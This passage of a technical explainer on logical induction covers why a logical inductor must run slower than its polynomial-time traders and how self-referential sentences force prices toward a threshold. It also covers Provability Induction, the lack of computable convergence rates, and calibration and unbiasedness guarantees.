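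For a sensor that delivers one bit a day, Mennen adds a symbol S to the language, where S(n) means that the nth bit is 1. On day n the deductive process produces either S(n) or its negation, and it may add consequences of the bits seen so far. If every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, a trader in Mennen's version can use the seventh bit on day 8 to decide whether to buy or sell S(8). Apart from prices, a trader in the original framework would have only the day number. The price of S(7) would help it only if the market had already priced S(7) correctly.

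The process may also deliver more bits each day, so the trader's time limit has to depend on the length of the process's output. If 2ⁿ new bits arrive on day n, a trader receives more than a billion on day 30, and a time limit polynomial in n alone would eventually be too short for it to read its input. In this case the trader can work from the bits alone, since any other sentences the process produces can be computed from them.

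Mennen's change makes the traders' time limit depend on the deductive process, unlike in the original framework. The standard process for Peano arithmetic has exponentially growing output, so the change would allow traders to run for exponential time. They might still need a version of the "maybe open" test, because the list of proved sentences doesn't immediately show whether another sentence follows from them by propositional logic. Checking every assignment of true and false can take exponentially longer than reading the list.

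## Why a logical inductor must be slower than its traders

Traders have to write their orders in polynomial time, while the market may take any finite time to compute its prices. No better algorithm could remove this imbalance, because every logical inductor for a theory like Peano arithmetic has it. Certain sentences are about their own prices, and if polynomial time were enough to price them, an efficient trader could work out those prices for itself and exploit the market.

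### Sentences about their own prices

Let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when P_n(χ_n), its own price on day n, is below 1/2. This argument requires one such sentence for every day, whereas the earlier example of an abrupt trader used only one.

A sentence can contain instructions for constructing itself, though it can't contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues define these sentences using Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies such instructions. The construction starts with a template that has a blank: "If you fill the blank in ___ with its own quoted text, the price of the resulting sentence on day n is below 1/2." Filling the blank with the quoted template produces a sentence about the price of the template filled with its own text, which is that same sentence.

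Peano arithmetic can express χ_n because the market is a program and arithmetic can describe what programs do. It also proves that χ_n holds if and only if P_n(χ_n) < 1/2. Writing χ_n down does not require running that program, so the sentences form an e.c. sequence. Each sentence is also decidable, because running the market's program yields the price, and the record of that computation can be turned into a proof or refutation of χ_n. So every share of χ_n eventually settles, though perhaps very late.

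### A trader that computes the price

Suppose a trader has enough time on day n to run the market's program and find P_n(χ_n). If the price is below 1/2, the trader buys one share of χ_n, and otherwise it sells one.

| Price of χ_n | Truth of χ_n | Trade | Gain once the share settles | Worst value before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | true | buy | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| $0.49 | true | buy | +$0.51 | −$0.49 |
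| $0.50 | false | sell | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| $0.80 | false | sell | +$0.80 | −$0.20 |

At a price of q, the trader gains 1 − q if it buys and q if it sells. It gains at least 50 cents whatever price the market sets, because the price of χ_n is always at least 1/2 away from the sentence's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false).

To bound its possible losses, the trader makes no new trade until it has verified that its previous share has settled. With unlimited time, it can do this by computing D_n and checking the plausible worlds. With polynomial time, it can use the "maybe open" test. It recovers its earlier trades by repeating the calculations that produced them.

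Now suppose k of the trader's shares have settled and at most one has not. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a share can settle only at its true value, so the settled shares have earned at least k/2 dollars in every plausible world. The open share can lose at most 50 cents, so the trader's net worth is at least (k − 1)/2 dollars. Every share settles and the trader eventually detects this, so it keeps trading and k grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, because its net worth grows without limit and never falls below −50 cents.

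### Why continuity does not help

The continuity requirement excluded the abrupt trader because its order was a formula that jumped from buying to selling as the price crossed 50 cents. The calculating trader's program compares the price with 50 cents before it writes the order, then writes either "buy 1 share of χ_n" or "sell 1 share of χ_n". Both orders are allowed because the number of shares in each is a constant, and a constant is a continuous function of the prices.

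This is consistent with the fixed-point argument, which finds harmless prices for any continuous order. That argument takes the order as given and then finds the price, whereas this trader's order depends on what the price turns out to be. If the order is to buy one share of χ_n, the harmless price is $1, and if the order is to sell one, it is $0. But the trader's calculation would have led it to sell at a price of $1 and to buy at a price of $0.

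Before LIA can price χ_n, it has to run the traders on its list. Suppose one of these traders tries to find the price by running LIA for day n. That copy of LIA has to run the traders too, including a second copy of the same trader, which runs LIA again, and so on. Without a time limit, this would never end. ECT stops the trader after f(n) steps, before it has found the price, and replaces its order with the zero order, so LIA can finish its own calculation.

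Giving traders the finished prices would do as much damage as giving them time to compute the prices themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a possible variant in which traders query the prices and reply with plain numbers of shares. If the replies could be any function of the exact prices, even a very fast trader could use the strategy above, so the variant would need some other limit on how sharply trades respond to prices.

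### No computable market withstands every computable trader

If traders had no time limit, then for any computable market and any deductive process for Peano arithmetic, a trader's program could contain the programs for both and run them to completion every day. Both programs always finish, so the trader is computable, and by the argument above it exploits the market. The definition of a logical inductor must therefore exclude some computable traders. This derivation needs a theory that can describe programs, as Peano arithmetic can.

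Whether a computable trader can exploit a computable market depends on which is fixed first. If the trader is fixed first, a computable market can read its order each day and choose prices that prevent exploitation, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove in Lemma 5.1.3. But every computable market has a computable trader that exploits it. LIA can respond to infinitely many traders because each one runs under a set time limit.

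*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves a related result about ordinary trading rather than logic. For every trader, it constructs a market in which every position the trader takes loses money, so the trader can break even only by never taking a position. It also notes that each computable predictor is defeated by a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one the predictor favours, much as χ_n is true when the market prices it as more likely false than true. But the constructed market is different for each trader, and no single market defeats them all. The logical induction criterion is harder to meet because it requires one market for all efficient traders.

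The market's computability also matters. With an oracle that decides whether any given program halts, one could use LIA's method against every computable trader, by checking each day whether a machine will finish and substituting the zero order if it won't. The resulting prices would withstand all computable traders, but no program could compute them, so they would not form a market in the sense of the 2016 paper.

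### A lower bound on the running time

With the polynomial time limit restored, the same argument gives a lower bound on a logical inductor's running time. For any polynomial p(n), such as n¹⁰, a logical inductor takes more than p(n) steps to price χ_n on all but finitely many days.

The derivation uses a trader that runs the market's program on day n for at most p(n) steps. If the program returns the price of χ_n in time, and the "maybe open" test shows that all the trader's earlier shares have settled, the trader buys or sells one share as before. Otherwise it does nothing. This trader runs in polynomial time. If the market were fast enough on infinitely many days, then each time the trader recognized that a share had settled, another fast day would eventually come, and the trader would make at least another 50 cents. It would therefore exploit the market, so the market would not be a logical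 inductor. This holds even if the fast days are as rare as days 10, 10¹⁰, 10¹⁰⁰ and so on, because exploitation has no deadline.

The bound holds for every program that computes these prices, because the trader can contain whichever program is fastest. It holds even for a program that outputs only whether the price is below 1/2, because that is all the trader uses.

The same bound also follows from Provability Induction (Garrabrant et al., Theorem 4.2.1). If every sentence in an e.c. sequence is a theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, and if every sentence is refutable, that price approaches $0. Suppose the nth sentence of a sequence is χ_n when p(n) steps are enough to find that its price is below $1/2, and "1+1=2" otherwise. Every sentence in this sequence is a theorem, so the prices must approach $1. Since χ_n appears only when its price is below $1/2, it can appear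 only finitely often. Now suppose the nth sentence of a second sequence is χ_n when p(n) steps are enough to find that its price is at least $1/2, and "1+1=3" otherwise. Every sentence in this sequence is refutable, so the prices must approach $0, and χ_n can again appear only finitely often.

The forum post *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* uses a more general principle to construct two logical inductors whose average is not a logical inductor. Suppose a program can compute the truth values of a sequence of sentences in f(n) steps. The post argues that if a market's prices do not converge to those truth values, a trader whose running time is polynomial in f(n) can easily exploit the market. The price of χ_n on day n is always off by at least 1/2, so these prices cannot converge to the truth values. If f(n) were polynomial for these sentences, an ordinary efficient trader could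 therefore exploit the market.

The bound applies only to the price of χ_n on day n. A market may price "1+1=2" almost instantly. It may also price χ_n correctly much later, when it has enough time to check what happened on day n even by a slow method. In the limit, the price of χ_n must go to $1 or $0.

### Paradox Resistance

Traders that cannot calculate the price of χ_n can still react to it, by using its symbol in a formula. On day n, such a trader might buy

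max(0, min(1, n × (1/2 − P_n(χ_n))))

shares of χ_n, or less if it already has open shares. On day 100 this is the buying half of the gradual order described earlier, with a full share at 49 cents or less. Since the trader buys only when the price is below 1/2, every share it buys is a share of a true sentence. If the price were 49 cents or less on infinitely many days, the trader would make at least 51 cents on each share and exploit the market. A second trader can sell χ_n when its price is above 1/2, when the sentence is always false. In a logical inductor, the price of χ_n on day n must therefore converge to 1/2.

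Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any threshold. Let p now be a rational number strictly between 0 and 1, and let the nth sentence in a sequence be true exactly when its price on day n is below p. Their Theorem 4.11.2, called Paradox Resistance, states that these prices converge to p. They compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim becomes false if the person grows confident that it is true, and true if they grow confident that it is false. Their belief ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell whether the scanner will show it below 80%.

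The price of χ_n must be very close to 1/2. The trader's formula multiplies the distance from 1/2 by n, but it could instead use a much larger number, as long as the trader can write it quickly. Starting from 2 and squaring n times gives 2^(2ⁿ), which takes only n short lines in the traders' notation. A trader using this factor buys a full share whenever the price is at least 1/2^(2ⁿ) below 1/2, so on all but finitely many days the price must be closer to 1/2 than that. For n = 10, the permitted distance is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸.

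The price can't stay at exactly 1/2, because then every χ_n would be false. A trader could sell a share for 50 cents, wait for it to settle, and sell another, without looking at the price. The price must therefore be below 1/2 on infinitely many days, by an amount too small for efficient traders to exploit. Similar reasoning applies to other thresholds. If the threshold is 80 cents and 90% of the sentences were true, someone who bought them at about 80 cents would make 10 cents a share on average. If only 70% were true, a seller would make the same amount. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the price must look 80% likely to be below the threshold and 20% likely to be above it under any efficient inspection.

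A price is a fraction, and a fraction that differs from 1/2 by less than 1/2^(2ⁿ) needs a denominator with at least 2ⁿ binary digits. For n = 100, that is more than 10³⁰ digits. So on all but finitely many of the days when χ_n is true, a logical inductor that writes its prices as ordinary fractions needs exponential time just to write this price.

### How large the gap has to be

Even a much better algorithm than LIA could not price χ_n in polynomial time and still satisfy the logical induction criterion. The traders must be limited to polynomial time and the market must be allowed to exceed it, because the market's prices can account for every efficient trader's order only if those traders cannot compute the prices first.

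If the traders are allowed more time, the inductor needs more time too. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines a version with exponential-time traders. By the same derivation, given any exponential bound, an inductor that withstands those traders must take more steps than that bound allows to price its own χ_n on all but finitely many days.

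These arguments leave open exactly how large the gap must be. The diagonal argument shows only that the running time must eventually exceed every polynomial. The function n^(log₂ n) does so, and for n = 1,000 it is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The argument from the number of digits gives a higher bound, but only for markets that write their prices as ordinary fractions. That bound would not apply to a market that could write prices as formulas, as traders write orders. LIA is also slow because it simulates a growing list of traders and searches through candidate price lists by brute force, and neither argument shows that a logical inductor must do these things.

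## What is learned in the limit and what is learned on time

*Logical Induction* (2016) proves two kinds of guarantee about a logical inductor's prices. A limit guarantee describes the eventual price of a single sentence, such as "prg(7)=0". A timely guarantee covers a sequence of sentences and describes the price of the nth sentence on day n, which may be long before the deductive process settles it. The polynomial time bound on traders hardly matters for limit guarantees, because a trader that lacks the time for a calculation today can make the same bet later. For timely guarantees, the bound determines which patterns the market has to learn.

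### Where prices end up

The most basic limit guarantee is that the price of every sentence converges (Theorem 4.1.1). If a price did not converge, it would cross some gap infinitely many times, for example from below 45 cents to above 55 and back. A trader could buy at 45 cents, sell at 55, and gain 10 cents each time. It would not need to determine whether the sentence is true, because it holds no shares after each sale.

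The trader never owns more than one share because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, buying ever larger batches would let its possible losses grow without bound. Its order for day n has 3n+2 equations, each containing day numbers of about log n digits, so writing the order takes roughly n log n steps.

The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability (Theorem 4.1.2). By a 1964 result of the logician Haim Gaifman, they do so if they meet three conditions: theorems have a limiting price of $1, refutable sentences have a limiting price of $0, and if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limiting prices of φ and ψ.

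If a theorem's price converges to 90 cents, then from some day s onward the theorem has been proved and its price stays below 95 cents. A trader that buys one share every day after day s gains at least 5 cents a day without risk. The trader's program can contain the number s even if nobody can calculate s. Its orders differ only in the day number, so the order for day n takes about log n steps to write.

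By non-dogmatism (Theorem 4.6.2), the limiting price of φ is above $0 if the theory cannot refute φ, and below $1 if the theory cannot prove φ. Suppose instead that the price of an irrefutable sentence φ fell toward zero. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. After a thousand shares, its net worth would be at least $999 in any world where φ is true, and some such world always remains plausible because the theory cannot refute φ. The trader would therefore exploit the market even if its shares never paid out.

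This trader takes about n³ log n steps to write its order for day n. For each of up to n price levels, it writes out its purchases on each earlier day. The formula for each purchase adds up the ones before it, so there are about n³ terms, each naming a day in about log n digits.

### Why slow calculations can wait

Some limit guarantees seem to need far more computation. By Uniform Non-Dogmatism (Theorem 4.6.3), if a program can produce a list of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, their limiting prices all stay above some fixed positive number. For example, start with pure logic and a symbol "∈" with no fixed meaning, and let the nth sentence state that the first n axioms of set theory hold. If the market treated the axioms as independent and gave each a probability of 50%, the prices of these sentences would approach zero as n grows. The theorem rules this out for a logical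 inductor, provided set theory is consistent.

The program that produces the list may be very slow, so the proof pads the list with trivial truths. If the next sentence takes a million steps to produce, the trader uses a sentence like "1+1=2" each day until it is ready. The padded list is efficiently computable (e.c.) and still contains every sentence of the original. The proof also repeats each sentence infinitely often, so that the trader encounters it again on days when its price is close to the limit.

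The same method works for a standard of prediction that no program can compute. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict a sequence of bits, which combines all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. One version of this ideal is the universal semimeasure, M. For a finite string of bits σ, M(σ) is the probability that a universal computer running a program generated by coin tosses will produce output beginning with σ. No program can compute M exactly, because that would require determining what every program will eventually output. But a program can approach M from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with σ.

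To compare this with a market, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on to the language, with no axioms about them. The string 011 then corresponds to the sentence "not b_1, and b_2, and b_3". Theorem 4.6.5 states that there is a constant C above zero such that, for every string σ, the limiting price of its sentence is at least C × M(σ).

The proof uses a series of traders. On day n, trader k compares each price with the best estimate of M(σ) that it can compute in polynomial time. It buys if the price is less than 1/(2(k+1)) of the estimate, and it never spends more than $1. The estimate is never too high, so a dollar spent this way buys shares that pay at least 2(k+1) dollars on average if M supplies the probabilities. If the theorem were false, trader k would eventually hold shares with an average payout of at least k+1 dollars. The shares must pay at least this average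 on some possible sequence of bits, so trader k could gain at least k dollars while risking only one.

A single trader can combine these opportunities by copying traders 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on, where the jth number is j × 2ʲ, and scaling their trades by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. It can lose at most $1 in total. The jth copy can gain at least j dollars, so the trader's gains have no upper limit and it exploits the market.

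Suppose the only short program that outputs a certain string takes 10³⁰ steps. A trader that can run the program for n² steps on day n cannot finish running it before day 10¹⁵. This delay does not hurt the trader, because if the limiting price is too low, the price will still be too low on day 10¹⁵ and on every later day. Any finite calculation eventually fits within the trader's daily time limit, so polynomial-time traders are enough to force the limiting prices to match an uncomputable standard.

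### What limits leave out

A reasoner's prices can converge to good limits even if it reasons very poorly before then. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could price every sentence at zero, search through all proofs, and raise a sentence to $1 when it finds a proof. Every theorem would end up at $1, but no one could ever learn more from the prices than from the list of proofs. A reasoner could also price both "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" at $1 until it finishes running prg on 7, and then correct them. The delay would not affect the limits, even though anyone who understands the two sentences can see that at most one is true.

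### Provability Induction

Provability Induction (Theorem 4.2.1) rules out this kind of waiting. For an efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, ..., the price of φ_n on day n approaches $1 as n grows. For an efficiently computable sequence of refutable sentences, it approaches $0.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a program prg whose running time grows very fast and which always outputs 0, 1 or 2. They assume the theory cannot prove that this holds for every n. But for each particular n, it can prove the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", because a complete record of the run can be turned into a proof. Let φ_n be that sentence, and let f(n) be the day φ_n settles.

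Suppose φ_n costs 80 cents or less on day n, for infinitely many n. The trader described earlier holds one share at a time and uses the "maybe open" test to see when that share has settled. It gains at least 20 cents on every share, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor can therefore price φ_n at 80 cents or less on day n for only finitely many n. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1, so the price must approach $1. For refutable sentences, the trader sells instead of buying.

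The conclusion holds however large f(n) is. If f(n) is 2ⁿ and the market has learned the pattern by day 100, it prices φ_100 close to $1 that day, about 10³⁰ days before the share settles. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy worked to verify them. After enough of the formulas had turned out to be correct, Hardy had good reason to trust new ones before they were proved.

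However, the market's limiting price for the general claim "prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input" is below $1, by non-dogmatism, because the claim is true but unprovable. Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner's confidence in such a generalization should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with coherent limiting probabilities can satisfy this requirement.

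### Quick to write, but not quick to prove

In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the patterns that a logical inductor must learn as those that a polynomial-time method can identify. To identify a pattern here, the method must write the right sentences in polynomial time, but it does not have to check that they are true.

Two sequences of sentences can describe the same program, prg. The nth sentence of the first is "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". The nth sentence of the second gives the actual output, so the sequence might begin "prg(1)=2", "prg(2)=0", "prg(3)=2". Both sequences consist entirely of theorems, and the proofs of both require running prg. But anyone can write the thousandth sentence of the first sequence immediately, while writing the thousandth sentence of the second requires knowing prg(1000). If there is no fast way to find the outputs, Provability Induction applies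 only to the first sequence.

The theorem would be false if it covered every computable sequence of theorems. The sentence χ_n is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A counterexample is the sequence whose nth member is χ_n if χ_n is true, and the negation of χ_n otherwise. All its members are theorems, and a program can produce them by running the market. But in a logical inductor, the day-n prices of χ_n and its negation both approach 50 cents, so the price of the nth member on day n also approaches 50 cents instead of $1.

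A logical inductor still learns slow sequences of theorems, but later. Padding works here too, with the sentence for day m being the latest one that a program working through the sequence has finished writing within m steps, or "1+1=2" if it has not finished any. The padded sequence is an e.c. sequence of theorems, so its prices approach $1. If the program takes 10¹² steps to reach and write a sentence far along the original sequence, the market will price that sentence close to $1 by about day 10¹². For the sequence of actual outputs, the market may still be far ahead of the deductive process, but this argument does not show that it is ahead of someone who simply runs prg.

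If a polynomial-time method generates programs that all halt, a logical inductor also learns on time to assign high probability to each of them halting, even if the nth program runs for far more than n days. The guarantee for programs that never halt is weaker, because the theory may be unable to prove that they run forever. But for any computable function g, the theory can prove that the nth program does not halt within g(n) steps, because running the program for that many steps verifies it. The logical inductor therefore learns to assign low probability to the nth program halting within g(n) steps, even if g grows very fast.

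### How far ahead the market looks

Checking the nth sentence on the nth day is an arbitrary choice, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... is an e.c. sequence of theorems, so are φ_2, φ_4, φ_6, ... and φ_3, φ_5, φ_7, .... The theorem applies to both, so the market learns at least two new sentences a day. It also applies to φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, ..., so the price of φ_{n²} on day n approaches $1. If the market has learned the pattern by day 100, its price for φ_{10,000} that day is close to $1. The same is true for any polynomial in place of n².

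This leeway does not generally extend to exponential jumps ahead in a sequence. If the nth sentence takes n² steps to write, sentence number 2ⁿ takes 4ⁿ steps, which is too many for an efficient trader on day n. Some sequences allow such jumps because their sentences are short. The number 2ⁿ has only n+1 binary digits, so a trader can write "prg(2ⁿ) is 0, 1 or 2" in about n steps. The market therefore learns about the input 2ⁿ on day n, even though running prg on that input may take far longer than running it on n.

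Persistence of Knowledge (Theorem 4.2.3) gives a condition under which prices that are accurate on day n stay accurate on later days. It applies when the limiting prices of an e.c. sequence of sentences come ever closer to some e.c. sequence of numbers. The largest error in the price of φ_n on any day from n onward then goes to zero as n grows. For example, the price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is close to $1 on day n and stays there while the deductive process has yet to prove the sentence.

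### Relations without answers

A logical inductor can learn how sentences are related before it learns which of them are true. For each n, exactly one of the sentences "prg(n)=0", "prg(n)=1" and "prg(n)=2" is true, but there may be no efficient way to tell which. By Theorem 4.5.1, their prices on day n must still add up to nearly $1.

Suppose the three prices keep adding up to only 90 cents. A trader can buy one share of each and wait. Once the deductive process settles that exactly one is true, the three shares together are worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader has gained 10 cents without needing to know which share will pay. If the prices add up to more than $1, the trader sells all three. The theorem extends to any linear relation that traders can write in polynomial time. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, exactly three of every seven sentences are true but it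 is hard to tell which three, and the seven prices eventually add up to about $3.

Claims about remote digits of π show what the theorems leave out. Let the nth sentence be the claim that the digit of π in position Ack(n,n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of powers of fixed height. Under its usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number with far more digits than the universe has atoms. The sentences are quick to write because they contain the formula for the position rather than the number itself. Each is provable or refutable, so its limiting price is $1 or $0. But unless there is an efficient way to predict these digits, no polynomial-time program can list which sentences have which limit, so Provability Induction does not determine their prices on day n.

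Preemptive Learning (Theorem 4.2.4) still constrains the prices of sentences like these. If the nth sentence in an e.c. sequence always reaches a price of at least 60 cents on day n or later, its price on day n cannot keep falling below 55 cents. Otherwise a trader could buy each such sentence early and sell it when its price rises. The theorem also holds in the other direction, for sentences whose prices will all fall. It makes the market adopt early any price level that it is bound to reach later, but it does not determine that level. For the digits of π, the level depends on how often the sentences are true.

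### How long learning can take

Learning a sequence of sentences "in a timely manner" means that for every error ε above zero, there is a day N after which the market's price for the nth sentence on day n is always within ε of the right value. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their definition doesn't limit how large N may be, so there is no date by which learning must begin.

The trader from Provability Induction can be extremely slow to exploit a wrong price. If every theorem costs 80 cents on its own day and the nth theorem settles on day 2ⁿ, the trader buys, as shown earlier, on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536. Between day 16 and day 65,536, the market underprices more than 65,000 theorems, and the trader can't buy any of them until the share it bought on day 16 settles. Its profits reach one dollar only on day 2^65,536. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they designed such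 traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer trader could exploit the market faster, though no trader can collect on a theorem before it settles.

The proof that LIA is a logical inductor limits how many dollars LIA can lose to a trader. LIA sets prices so that its combined trader gains less than $1 over all time. For every whole number b above zero, the combined trader includes a copy of the kth trader on the list that has a budget of b dollars, meaning that it can lose at most that much, scaled down by a factor of 2^(k+b). All the other traders in the mixture can lose at most $2 in total. From day k onward, the kth trader therefore gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars on this budget.

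Even for the hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, this sum is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. At 20 cents a share, LIA could sell that trader nearly 4 × 10³¹ underpriced theorems without violating the bound. If the nth theorem settles on day 2ⁿ, the trader would buy the last of them on a day whose number is a tower of powers of 2 with more than 10³¹ levels. LIA may do much better, since other traders may correct the same prices sooner. The bound also does not limit when the last mistake happens, so LIA could price a sequence correctly for a trillion days and then underprice one more theorem.

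### No computable rate of convergence

Proposition 5.5.1 shows that no program can calculate how long to wait before trusting a logical inductor's price, if the inductor's theory can describe programs. Such a program would have to give, for every sentence φ and every error ε, a day after which the price of φ is always above 1 − ε, provided that φ is a theorem.

To prove this, assume that a program does compute f, and take any sentence φ. Run two searches side by side:

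- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search for a low price never does, because f guarantees that the price is higher on all those days. If φ is not a theorem, the search for a proof never succeeds, and the limiting price of φ is below $1 by non-dogmatism. If the limit is 90 cents, for example, the price stays below 95 cents from some day onward, so the search for a low price succeeds with b = 20. Exactly one of the two searches therefore succeeds, so running both would decide whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can compute f.

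This result holds for every logical inductor, however fast or well designed, because the proof uses only properties that all logical inductors have. The result also rules out a general formula for the delay in Provability Induction. The sequence φ, φ, φ, ... is e.c., so a program that could calculate the delay for every e.c. sequence of theorems could calculate it for this one, and that would give f. Bounds for particular sentences or sequences remain possible. For instance, someone who has already proved φ may be able to work out when a given inductor will price it above 99 cents.

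### Does any of this apply to an actual day?

Closure under Finite Perturbations (Theorem 4.6.1) states that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor remains one after someone sets all its prices to zero on day 23. The same is true if someone sets every price to zero for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days.

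The proof has to handle traders whose orders depend on old prices. Suppose a trader exploits the ruined market, and each day it buys a number of shares equal to the price of some sentence on day 23. In the original market, that price is different, so the trader might buy a different number of shares every day. A new trader avoids this by copying the first trader's orders and replacing every reference to a changed price with the price from the ruined market. It only needs a fixed table of those prices, so it is still efficient. After the last changed day, both traders make the same trades at the same prices, so their net worths differ by at most a fixed amount. The new trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

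The logical induction criterion alone guarantees no reasonable-sounding property of the prices on any particular day or finite set of days. For example, it does not guarantee that a logical inductor prices "1+1=2" above 50 cents on day 1,000, because changing that one price to zero in any logical inductor produces another logical inductor.

Many results about limits in other fields come with rates of convergence that make them useful in practice. The share of heads in a series of fair coin tosses approaches one half, and we can calculate that after 10,000 tosses it will be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. There is no general calculation like this for logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as having "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds".

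The criterion does rule out some reasoners, so the complaint goes too far if it means that the criterion accepts any behavior. One example is the reasoner that prices sentences at zero until it finds a proof. If the proof of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" always arrives after day n, this reasoner is wrong about the nth sentence on day n for every n. Correcting its prices on a finite number of days would not make it a logical inductor. A logical inductor may also be wrong for a very long time, but it is wrong about the nth sentence on day n for only finitely many n, so it eventually prices these sentences correctly before their proofs arrive.

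Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare the inductors to Solomonoff's theory, which is also impractical but describes an ideal that practical methods can imitate. The comparison supports the criterion as a definition of good reasoning in the long run, but it gives no reason to rely on a particular price today. One would have to study a particular algorithm to find such a reason. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute its prices and how quickly those prices converge, and they leave its size as an open problem.

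## Calibration and unbiasedness

The prices of sentences in a sequence can match how often such sentences are true, even if nobody can quickly tell which ones are true. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability near 80% are true, and likewise for every other probability. The bias on a group of sentences is their average price minus the fraction that are true. If a market prices a hundred sentences at 80 cents each and only 60 are true, the bias is 20 cents.

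A market can easily be calibrated and still be biased. If the market in this example also charged 80 cents for a hundred sentences it had already proved, 160 of the 200 sentences at that price would be true. That is exactly 80%, even though the market overprices half of them and underprices the other half. Anyone who leaves out the proved sentences finds the 20-cent bias again. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also require that no efficient method be able to detect a predictable bias.

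### Selecting sentences by formula

To specify which groups they cover, the theorems give each sentence in a sequence a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 puts the sentence in the group, 0 leaves it out, and 0.5 counts it as half a member. A weighting is market-generable if a program can write the nth weight, in time polynomial in n, as an expressible feature, which is the kind of formula traders use. The formula may refer to any prices up to day n. A weighting is divergent if its weights add up to infinity, so the group never runs out of sentences.

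For example, a weighting can pick out the days on which φ_n costs more than 50 cents. Because the formula must be continuous, the weight is 0 at 50 cents or less, rises linearly to 1 at 51 cents, and stays there. A price of 50.4 cents gets a weight of 0.4. A weighting can also pick out a range of prices by taking the smaller of two such weights, one for each end of the range.

As with traders' orders, the time limit applies only to writing the formula, so a weighting can use information that no efficient trader could compute. Suppose prg(n) is more likely to be 2 when another slow program, helper, outputs 17 on the same input. Running helper may take too long, but a formula can refer to the price of "helper(n)=17" and give weight only to the days when that price is above 90 cents. If market prices reflect any information about helper's outputs, the weighting benefits from it.

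The theorems would be false with a sharp cutoff in place of the gradual one. The sentence χ_n is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, which happens on infinitely many days for every logical inductor. A rule that selected χ_n on exactly those days would select only true sentences, at an average price below 50 cents, so the bias would be at least 50 cents in size. But on all but finitely many of those days, the price is within 1/2^(2ⁿ) dollars of 50 cents, so a gradual cutoff one cent wide gives χ_n a weight of at most 100/2^(2ⁿ). These weights have a finite sum, so the weighting is not divergent and the theorems do not apply to it.

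Research on ordinary forecasting uses the same remedy. In 2004 Kakade and Foster introduced weak calibration, which replaces sharp cutoffs with continuous weights. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that a deterministic procedure can guarantee weak calibration but not the ordinary kind. The procedure takes the forecast as one of its own inputs and solves for a self-consistent forecast, which exists because the weights are continuous. Continuous calibration is stronger than weak calibration and covers infinitely many weightings, but *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) proves that a single countable list of them is enough to test for it.

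LIA also has to solve a fixed-point problem every day to find prices at which its combined trader cannot profit. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) proves a computational lower bound for weak calibration and suggests that the difficulty may come from finding a fixed point.

### Bias that keeps returning to zero

Let φ_1, φ_2, ... be an e.c. sequence of decidable sentences, and let t_i be 1 if φ_i is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. For weights w_1, w_2, ..., the bias up to day n is

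B_n = [w_1(P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + ... + w_n(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)] / (w_1 + ... + w_n).

By Recurring Unbiasedness (Theorem 4.3.6), zero is a limit point of B_n for every market-generable divergent weighting, meaning that B_n comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. Therefore, if B_n converges, it converges to zero.

Recurring Calibration (Theorem 4.3.3) follows from choosing weights that pick out a range of prices, such as 79 to 81 cents. If the market's prices fall in that range often enough for the sum of the weights to diverge, the fraction of true sentences among those priced in that range has a limit point between 79% and 81%. If the fraction converges, its limit is also between 79% and 81%.

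Both theorems require that a program be able to write φ_n and the formula for w_n in time polynomial in n. Neither limits how long it takes to decide φ_n or how late the deductive process settles it.

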